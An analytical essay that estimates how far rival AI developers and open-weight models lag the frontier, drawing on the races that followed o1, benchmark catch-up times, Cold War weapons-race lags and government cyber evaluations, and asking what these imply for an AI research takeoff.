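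Even so, a rival could infer a good deal. It could see that the method worked at scale and so deserved a large share of its computing budget. The biggest gains were in mathematics, coding and science, where a computer can often check answers, while users did not prefer o1's preview version on some ordinary writing tasks. This suggested that problems with checkable answers were a good place to start. In the published examples, the model corrected its mistakes and tried another approach when it got stuck, which showed rivals what successful training looked like.

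The value of these clues depended on what a rival already had. Google DeepMind had published related research with the University of California, Berkeley a month earlier, as *o1* (2024) notes, so it knew about the benefits of extra thinking time. It could learn from o1 how much large-scale reinforcement learning added. Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had strong conventional models and could infer that a new stage of training would improve them. For Anthropic, whose models were already popular with programmers, the gains in coding were probably the most interesting.

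DeepSeek's researchers had published a suitable algorithm earlier in 2024, and by December the company had a strong base model. It still had to guess how to reward the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple solution. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The score depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model used the required format, and no human judged the steps in between. During this training, the model's accuracy on the same mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, slightly above the figure OpenAI had announced for o1.

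| Date | Developer | Reasoning model | Days after the o1 announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite (preview) | 69 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI | Grok 3 | 158 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |
| 25 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 194 |

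DeepSeek took longer to match the performance of o1's preview version than to produce a similar model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found DeepSeek-R1 12.1 points behind the preview on a set of reasoning tests. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI announced the preview.

The announcement cannot explain all of this. Ten weeks is little time for a company starting from nothing, and Cloutier and colleagues write that every major laboratory was publishing research on extra thinking time by mid-2024. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* says many laboratories had long aimed to combine language models with the kind of reinforcement learning used to master the board game Go. But Buck had heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about the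 technique. Most likely, shared inputs had prepared several companies to build reasoning models, and o1 convinced them to commit to one approach.

Hardware doesn't seem to have determined which developers quickly followed their rivals. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much computing power to train as DeepSeek-R1, yet the two models came out four weeks apart.

The table also leaves out the time OpenAI spent on the project before announcing it. Buck dates the project, then known as Q*, to November 2023 at the latest, so OpenAI kept it secret for about 10 months. DeepSeek-R1 came four months after the announcement and 14 months after November 2023. The real lag was probably longer than four months, but it was shorter than 14, because the 14 months run from an early version of OpenAI's work to a finished DeepSeek product.

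### Catching up in 2026

Rivals kept catching up at a similar speed after attention moved from reasoning to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Cloutier and colleagues date this shift to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On their agent tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months.

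A company can collect the outputs of a rival's product and train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. Some developers also publish their models' weights, which makes copying easier still. Buck suspects that developers of open-weight models rely heavily on distillation, so their scores make their methods look closer to their rivals' than they are. This matters at the automation threshold because a company that has matched a rival by imitation may not be able to keep advancing when there is nothing new to imitate.

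On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. The models scored 0.3 points apart on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Neither company could have built its model in response to the other's launch. Common inputs are a better explanation for the near-tie, although one company may have chosen its launch date to match the other's.

### How often the lead changes

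GPT-4 topped the Epoch index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader changed 17 times.

The leading model has changed more often than the leading company. OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro followed one another at the top in 2025. On the scores that Epoch publishes, OpenAI led from 10 June 2025 until the data end in mid-June 2026, except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

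Frequent releases also shorten each model's time at the top. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, down from every 120 days in the preceding reasoning era. If a company divides one large improvement among three releases, the index records three leading models instead of one, even though no rival has gotten closer.

A better measure of closeness is how long another company takes to match a leading model's score. The catch-up times below come from Epoch's release dates and scores.

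| Leading model | Released | First model from another company to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 70 |
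| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |

The median wait is nine weeks. The individual figures are rough because Epoch counts any increase in score as a new lead, and many differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Still, the American companies' public models have been about two months apart, rather than a year.

Their internal systems may be closer together or further apart than their public ones. A release date depends on when a company finishes a model and how long it then holds the model back. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, it released Fable, the related public model, 114 days later. With waits that different, two companies that launched on the same day could have finished their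 models three and a half months apart, which is longer than any of the waits in the table.

Outsiders have little way of checking whether rival developers are advancing at a similar pace. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that the abilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess.

There are reasons to think the hidden gaps have been small. Most researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* believed that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of their public ones. Secrecy can lower a company's valuation, which depends on investors believing that it has the best technology. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, said, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." But when releases are 51 days apart, being one release ahead could account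 for most of a nine-week lead.

### Whether these forces survive automation

A company has a new reason to keep its AI systems to itself once they can do research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The sample was not random, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, so the split is not a reliable measure of opinion in the field.

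Twelve interviewees said a company might hold a model back to avoid speeding up its competitors' research, and ten cited the shortage of computing power, since chips serving customers cannot be used for research at the same time. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. But ten cited the need for revenue and investment as a reason to release models, and a start-up founder argued that companies that have to raise another $20 billion every year cannot hold a model back.

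Competition has so far encouraged companies to release models quickly, which helps their rivals keep up. Buck expects this to change if AI speeds up one company's research enough to put it clearly ahead, since that company would be under less pressure to release anything. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, made a similar prediction to Transformer. A close race may therefore stay close, while a company that gets ahead can use secrecy to extend its lead.

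Rivals hardly need a demonstration to know that automated research is worth pursuing. Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that it is an explicit goal of every leading American laboratory, although he expects it to happen almost entirely out of public view. Rivals would then lack evidence about which method works. Many laboratories also wanted to build reasoning models before o1, and its announcement still seems to have helped them.

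Three of the interviewees doubted that any company could keep its advantage. Like Harms, they pointed to job changes and espionage, but they also mentioned parallel discovery. Job changes should matter less as automation proceeds, because automated researchers do not resign and join a competitor, and fewer people will understand the work in detail. Theft could matter more, because a stolen copy of the model is also a copy of the research staff. Parallel discovery seems the most likely to continue despite secrecy. If two companies train their automated researchers on similar data with similar methods, those researchers may well try similar ideas in a similar order.

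Rival developers may not be able to try equally many ideas, however. DeepSeek followed o1 with far less computing power than xAI because its human researchers made good choices about what to train. Once AI does the research, a company that is short of chips cannot make up for the shortage by hiring talented people. This is a particular problem for Chinese developers while export controls last. American companies can buy from the same suppliers, though the richest can buy the most.

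Automated researchers would probably also be good at copying rivals' advances. After OpenAI released o1, human researchers had to work out which explanation of how it worked was right. A laboratory could test all the explanations at once if it had thousands of capable automated researchers and enough chips for the experiments. A company close to the threshold of automated AI research would nearly have such researchers.

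Faster copying may only preserve the existing gap. DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. If automated researchers cut that delay to 13 days but the leader also progressed ten times as fast, the follower would be no closer in capability, because the leader would make as much progress in 13 days as it used to make in 130.

A follower also can't start copying a breakthrough until it knows the breakthrough exists. If the leader kept it secret for six months, the leader would make as much progress in those months as it would have made in five years at the old pace. Faster copying would not shorten that delay, so the follower could get the breakthrough sooner only by discovering it independently.

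## How close the Cold War technology races were

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build the same weapons and rockets, and each tried to hide its work from the other. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six of these races and estimates the lag between the two countries in each: 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for the satellite, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. However, none of his six lags falls between four months and three years.

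The lags are also measured between different kinds of events. Bostrom dates ICBMs by when each side deployed them, but satellites and astronauts by their first flight. His table dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953, but his lag of 36 months fits only a later bomb, from 1955. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives the same years for three of the technologies, but he took them from Bostrom, so they aren't independent confirmation.

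The table below separates the first successful test or flight from the first practical version. It adds reconnaissance satellites and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, which Bostrom leaves out.

| Technology | First US success | First Soviet success | Lag at first success | Lag in usable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 49 months, USSR behind | About 6 years, USSR behind |
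| Hydrogen bomb (two-stage) | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | 37 months, USSR behind | At least 1½ years, USSR behind |
| Submarine-launched missile | 20 July 1960 | 16 September 1955 | 58 months, US behind | About 7 years, USSR behind |
| ICBM | 28 November 1958 | 21 August 1957 | 15 months, US behind | 4 months, USSR behind |
| Satellite | 31 January 1958 | 4 October 1957 | 4 months, US behind | The same |
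| Human spaceflight | 5 May 1961 | 12 April 1961 | 23 days, US behind | 10 months, US behind |
| Reconnaissance satellite | 19 August 1960 | 29 April 1962 | 20 months, USSR behind | About 3½ years, USSR behind |
| Multiple-warhead missile | August 1968 | 1973 | About 5 years, USSR behind | About 5 years, USSR behind |

The choice of milestone can change which country came first. The Soviet R-7 missile flew 15 months before an American Atlas flew its full range, but the Atlas went on duty in September 1959 and the R-7 in January 1960. The race to launch ballistic missiles from submarines could be called a Soviet win by five years, a near-tie, or an American win by seven years. The Soviet submarine that fired one in 1955 had to surface first, and the missile could travel only about 150 kilometres. The American Polaris of 1960 was launched under water and could travel about 2,200 kilometres.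 Soviet engineers managed an experimental underwater launch 52 days later, but their navy had no comparable fleet until about 1968.

The other usable dates also involve some judgement. Soviet airmen first dropped an atomic bomb in October 1951, six years after Hiroshima. The Soviet military accepted its Zenit spy satellite for regular service in March 1964. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, but Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight three weeks later did not reach orbit. John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth ten months after Gagarin's flight.

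The median of the eight lags between first successes is about 28 months. It drops to about 12 months if the Soviet hydrogen device of 1953 counts as a success and the submarine race is measured by underwater launches. If an AI takeoff lasted 17 months, as Chan and colleagues' central estimates imply, a rival 28 months behind would cross the automation threshold about 11 months after the takeoff ended, while a rival 12 months behind would cross about 5 months before the end.

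### The hydrogen bomb

A fission bomb splits heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones. In the standard two-stage design, radiation from an exploding fission bomb compresses a separate package of fusion fuel. Designers can make such a bomb almost as powerful as they like. The first two-stage device, the American Mike, exploded in November 1952 with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT. It weighed more than 70 tonnes with its refrigeration equipment, so no aircraft could have carried it.

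On 12 August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a single-stage device with layers of fusion fuel and uranium around a fission core. It had the force of 400,000 tons of TNT, and a bomber could carry it. Ord notes that it got most of its power from fission. The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage bomb in November 1955. It was nine months behind the United States if the 1953 device counts as a hydrogen bomb, and nearly 37 months behind if it does not.

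The nine-month figure is unfair to the Americans because it is based on a stricter standard for them than for the Soviets. If any test that fused some hydrogen counts, the United States succeeded in May 1951 with a test called George, 27 months before the Soviet Union. If the device must also fit in an aircraft, the Soviet Union was about half a year ahead, since the Americans had no such device until early 1954.

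For most purposes, the Soviet lag behind the United States in building a hydrogen bomb is best put at three years. The main attraction of the hydrogen bomb was that it removed the limit on a bomb's power, and the 1953 Soviet design did not do this. The Americans had already got a yield equivalent to 500,000 tons of TNT from a pure fission bomb in November 1952. The Soviet device was an impressive weapon, but it did not show that the Soviet Union had caught up.

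The Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb three years after the United States because its physicists thought of the design three years later. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out the design in March 1951, and the United States tested it 20 months later in the Mike shot. Soviet physicists arrived at the idea in the spring of 1954 and also took about 20 months to test it.

Dates for the automation threshold could mislead in the same way if one laboratory announced the day AI took over nearly all of its research and another announced the day AI took over its coding.

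### What made lags short or long

Both sides started from the same published physics, which let countries begin work at about the same time but did little to keep them level afterwards. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938 and published his result almost immediately. According to Ord, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realised independently, within about a week, that fission might produce a chain reaction. Five powers started bomb programmes during the Second World War, but only the United States, with British help, finished a bomb before the war ended.

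Money largely explains the difference between the atomic bomb projects. The United States spent more than 100 times as much on the bomb in the last three years of the war effort as in the three years before, and by June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people. The Soviet project of 1943 had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, in a country fighting off an invasion. Bad luck also mattered, because German physicists mismeasured the properties of graphite and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. They never found the mistake, and had to rely on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging.

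Espionage shortened the Soviet lag. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors with a uniform mixture of uranium and the material that slows neutrons down, and had concluded that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which was extremely hard to make. Spies' reports in 1943 corrected this and introduced them to plutonium, a much easier route to a bomb. In October 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs described the American plutonium bomb to the Soviets in detail. Ord cites estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, so without it the lag of 49 months might have been five or six years.

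The bombing of Hiroshima had a large demonstration effect because it proved that an atomic bomb was feasible. Until then, a government that paid for a bomb programme risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. Ord considers the bomb's feasibility one of the most important secrets of all, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as the bombing revealed it. American attempts at secrecy sometimes revealed information too. Soviet scientists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. Later they compared two editions of an official American report, noticed that a sentence was missing from the second, and learned of a serious reactor problem that the Americans had meant to conceal.

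Ord concludes from this history that even an AI laboratory with security as good as that of Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, would probably lose its key ideas within about two months to two years, and that its rivals would then be only just behind. The atomic bomb is good evidence that ideas leak, but not that rivals are then close behind. Fuchs's description reached the Soviet Union almost four years before the Soviet test. In the meantime the country had to find uranium and build an industry to process it. By the end of the war the Americans and British controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, and the uranium that Soviet troops found in Germany saved about a year on the first plutonium reactor. An AI company that stole a rival's finished model could use it without building anything comparable, provided it had enough chips.

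The three shortest lags in the table come from effectively a single race, because versions of the R-7, the first Soviet ICBM, also launched the Sputnik satellite and Gagarin. Soviet engineers had designed the R-7 for a very heavy warhead, which made it powerful enough for spacecraft. The United States was also spending heavily on long-range rockets by the mid-1950s, so funding was much better matched than in the race for the atomic bomb. In the summer of 1955, the two governments announced within days of each other that they would launch satellites during an international scientific year that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. This shared 18-month window makes the four-month gap between their first satellites less remarkable.

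Multiple-warhead missiles required small warheads, precise guidance and compact computers, and Soviet industry was weak at making the computers. Different priorities also lengthened some lags. The Soviet Union relied mainly on land-based missiles, so its slowness in building a submarine fleet like the American one was partly a choice and is a poor measure of how quickly it could have caught up.

### The American atomic monopoly

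For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage in this period, or could have achieved one. It could in theory have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy any Soviet nuclear programme. It could also have offered to give up its bombs in exchange for a strong world government. The Baruch Plan, a version of this offer, failed in 1946.

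The threat would have been weaker than it sounds. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. It kept them in pieces, and a team of about 40 people needed two days to put one together. In 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry them, all propeller-driven B-29s. These planes could not reach most Soviet targets and return without foreign bases, and Soviet jet fighters were increasingly able to shoot them down.

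In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. Readers of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world by attacking early. One reader thought it could have, but another objected that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Harmon's figures support the objection. The United States did not have hundreds of bombs until about the time the Soviet Union tested its first, so it spent most of its four-year lead on production.

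American leaders also didn't know how soon their nuclear monopoly would end. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. A government that expects its monopoly to last another four years sees less reason to use it right away.

Some people wanted to attack the Soviet Union anyway. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the plutonium bomb, believed that war was inevitable. He reportedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Bostrom cautions that von Neumann may have said it to impress anti-communists in the defence establishment. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten war to make Stalin accept international control of the bomb. Support for preventive war continued after the American nuclear monopoly ended. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the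 secretary of the navy, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech. A week later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for similar remarks.

President Truman rejected preventive war, surely in part because of the moral and political consequences of killing millions of people. But the attack would probably not have worked, so it is hard to say how much his decision reflected restraint. The case is therefore poor evidence of how a state with a much larger lead would act. Bostrom imagines a country so advanced that it could disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. Few of the considerations that held back the United States in the 1940s would apply to such a country.

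### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in ICBMs. Air force and CIA analysts expected it to have several hundred by about 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap" in 1960.

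The missile gap favored the United States. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, repeats an account by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the time. Ellsberg recalled a 1961 intelligence estimate that gave the Soviet Union four ICBMs, against about 40 American ones. The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. Either number is a small fraction of what analysts had predicted. Photographs from the first American spy satellites did much to settle the question.

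The Soviet Union had flown an ICBM first, but the analysts had confused that test with usable deployment. The R-7 took many hours to prepare for launch and needed an enormous launch pad that was easy to see and bomb, so Soviet planners built only a few and waited for a better missile.

The Bulletin article argues that the mistake hastened the arrival of ICBMs, and that better intelligence could have delayed them. This is doubtful for the first missiles, because President Eisenhower had given the ICBM programme the highest national priority in September 1955, two years before Sputnik. The false belief probably had more effect on the number of missiles built. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs, most of them built after its leaders knew that the gap was imaginary. By the time they knew, the air force, the manufacturers and a president who had promised more missiles all had reasons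 to continue.

The Bulletin article notes that the army and navy had doubted the high estimates but had little influence. They had their own financial interest in the question, since the missiles belonged to the air force, which competed with them for money. A government trying to find out how close its rivals are may likewise find that everyone able to inform it has a budget at stake.

Khrushchev's bluff also turned out badly for him. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States knew it was stronger. The following year the Soviet Union placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for its lack of ICBMs, and the resulting crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

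The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, had begun with a similar mistake. Its scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a large programme because it expected the work to take three or four years. The Bulletin article concedes that the scientists were right to press ahead, given what they knew. Ord is puzzled that the Americans and British made so little effort to spy on the German programme. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, he left the project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. In both cases, fear of a close rival helped set off a huge effort that continued after the fear had proved unfounded.

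### Racing for prestige

Prestige was another reason to race. In *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, Barnhart (2022) defines a prestige race as one in which states respond to each other's achievements in order to look superior, whether or not the achievements make them safer. She argues that the space race was one. At the height of the space race, the United States spent more than 4% of its federal budget on space and technology.

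According to Barnhart, an achievement brings prestige if few others can match it, it attracts attention, and non-experts can understand it. A state racing for security can be content with parity, but the leading state in a prestige race usually wants to stay ahead. Being second in a new technology brings little admiration, so the 23 days between Gagarin's flight and Shepard's mattered a great deal. NASA might have sent Shepard up first if it had not added another unmanned test in March 1961. Three weeks after Shepard's flight, Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon, a contest in which the Soviet lead was much smaller.

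Prestige also affects what rivals know about each other, because an achievement must be public to impress anyone, while a weapon can protect a country even if it is secret. The Soviet Union announced Gagarin's flight while he was still in orbit, but the United States disguised its first spy satellites as a scientific programme. AI companies have reasons both to publicise their progress, which attracts investors, and to keep it secret, which protects a lead.

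### Limits of the comparison with AI

The list of races favours technologies that both sides built. The Soviet Union never landed anyone on the Moon and never put a stealth aircraft like the American F-117 into service. The United States never deployed anything like the Soviet system for sending nuclear warheads part of the way around the Earth in orbit. Counting these three as races with an infinite lag raises the median lag at first success from about 28 months to 49. The choice of these three is arbitrary, but leaving out every such case makes the rivals look closer than they were.

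A more serious difference is that atomic bombs do not help to design better atomic bombs. The United States was four years ahead in fission bombs and three years ahead in two-stage hydrogen bombs, so its lead did not grow. An AI company that crossed the automation threshold four years before its rival would have automated researchers working on better AI throughout those years. The Cold War lags therefore give some indication of how far apart rivals might be when they reach the threshold, but almost none of how the gap would change afterwards.

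The Cold War races are more informative about the United States and China than about OpenAI and Anthropic, because the American and Soviet programmes had no common suppliers, investors or job market to keep them close together.

Most of the Cold War technologies also needed new factories, which slowed the follower and delayed the leader's use of its invention. Bostrom suggests that mathematical discoveries may be a closer parallel to AI, because they need no such infrastructure. By the early 1970s, cryptographers at a British intelligence agency had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics discovered them independently and published them in 1976 and 1978. A lag of several years is therefore possible even when no new factories are needed, if the leader keeps quiet and nobody else knows there is anything to find. AI is between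 the two cases, since a company can copy a model in minutes but needs large data centres to run it as a research workforce.

Nuclear tests are hard to hide because they leave physical traces, and automated AI research would leave no comparable trace. The Soviet government did not announce its first nuclear test, but within days an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from it over the Pacific, and Truman told the public three weeks later.

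## How soon open-weight models would follow

Several AI developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download. If one of these models could do nearly all AI research, anyone with enough hardware could use it to cross the automation threshold. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are roughly three to eight months behind the best closed models, which only their developers can run. The estimate depends on the test and on what counts as catching up.

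### Measurements of the lag

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the models' scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations.

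That rule is generous, because an open model can pass it while probably being worse. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores supports the longer figure, since open models were 8 points behind, or a little over six months of progress at 15 points a year.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking ability for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one five months older. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 matched only a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse.

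AISI estimates that open models lag by 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, so the narrower gap is not evidence that open models are catching up in AI research.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests a wider range of skills. In May 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind across hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model to be about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

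Newer measurements fall in the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The most recent figures, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), are counts of the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

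| Date | Source | Subject of the test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | Open models generally | 7 months |
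| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Benchmark scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Benchmark scores | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The tests differ too much for the table to show a trend.

### Why the lag in research is probably longer

Open models do best on public tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, which were chosen before CAISI saw the results and were not all public. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. It matched Claude Opus 4.8 on a public set of graduate-level science questions, where both scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 scored 61% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%.

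*How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would raise Epoch's estimate of the gap from four months to nearly eight. The likely reason is that developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, and Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do so more aggressively.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its published benchmark results, taken at face value, suggested that it had caught up with American models one to seven weeks old, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it behind the best American models in a simulated network attack, where it reached step 17 on average and they reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting a web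 browser flaw, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best models did in 20.

AI research is more like a 20-hour network attack or a software project than an exam, because mistakes accumulate over many steps. Six to eight months is therefore a better guess than four for how far open-weight models lag in research ability. It is still a guess, since these tests don't measure how well a model chooses a research question. The tests may also slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best out of them. AISI also treats its network results as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks.

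All these lags run from one public release to another, so they leave out the time the leader spends using its model privately. Outsiders who need the published weights are behind by

lag = time between the public releases + time the leader held its model back

If the leader holds its model back for 114 days before releasing it, as Anthropic may have done with Fable, a lag of four months behind the public release becomes a true lag of almost eight months, and a lag of eight months becomes almost twelve. On Chan and colleagues' central estimates, the leader's software would be about four times as good after eight months of takeoff as at the start, and 13 times as good after twelve. Takeoff would still be under way in both cases, but the newcomers would start well behind. If the leader never released its model, there would be no public date from which to measure the lag.

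### A model without the hardware

Downloading the weights gives a follower a model that can do the research, but to take part in a takeoff it also needs hardware to run many copies of the model and hardware for the experiments those copies design.

Suppose a frontier developer has a million chips and uses half to run two million automated researchers, the low end of Chan and colleagues' estimate, and half for experiments. Another organisation has the same weights and a hundredth of the chips, which it divides in the same way.

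| | Frontier developer | Holder of the same weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that run automated researchers | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Automated researchers | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Chips for experiments | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Time to run an experiment that takes the developer one day on all its experiment chips | 1 day | 100 days |

The smaller organisation would still have a research staff several times larger than that of any AI company today. Judged by labour alone, it would have crossed the automation threshold.

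However, its automated researchers would have very few chips for experiments. A company with 2,000 human researchers and 500,000 chips for experiments has 250 chips per researcher, whereas in the example four automated researchers share one chip. The frontier developer has the same ratio of automated researchers to chips, but it can run experiments 100 times as large. The smaller organisation could move chips from running researchers to running experiments, but even if it used all 10,000 for experiments, it would have only a fiftieth of the developer's experimental capacity and no researchers to design the experiments.

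How much this matters depends on whether small experiments are enough for rapid progress. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs to larger ones. If automated researchers get better at extrapolating, 5,000 chips might be enough. But small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. In that case, the smaller organisation might automate its research without getting a takeoff. The frontier developer would face the same obstacle, but with far more hardware.

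More efficient software would help the smaller organisation, but slowly. It would need a hundredfold improvement in efficiency to run two million researchers on its own chips. If efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, this would take about 30 months, and the frontier developer would be improving too.

Open models are often cheap to run, so developers can do more with limited hardware. AISI's longest network runs cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, prices are only a rough guide to the hardware a model requires, and the cheapest of these models was also the weakest at the attack.

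A home computer may eventually run a capable model. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year. But a home computer that could run one automated researcher still couldn't run a whole research workforce.

### From a few crossings to many

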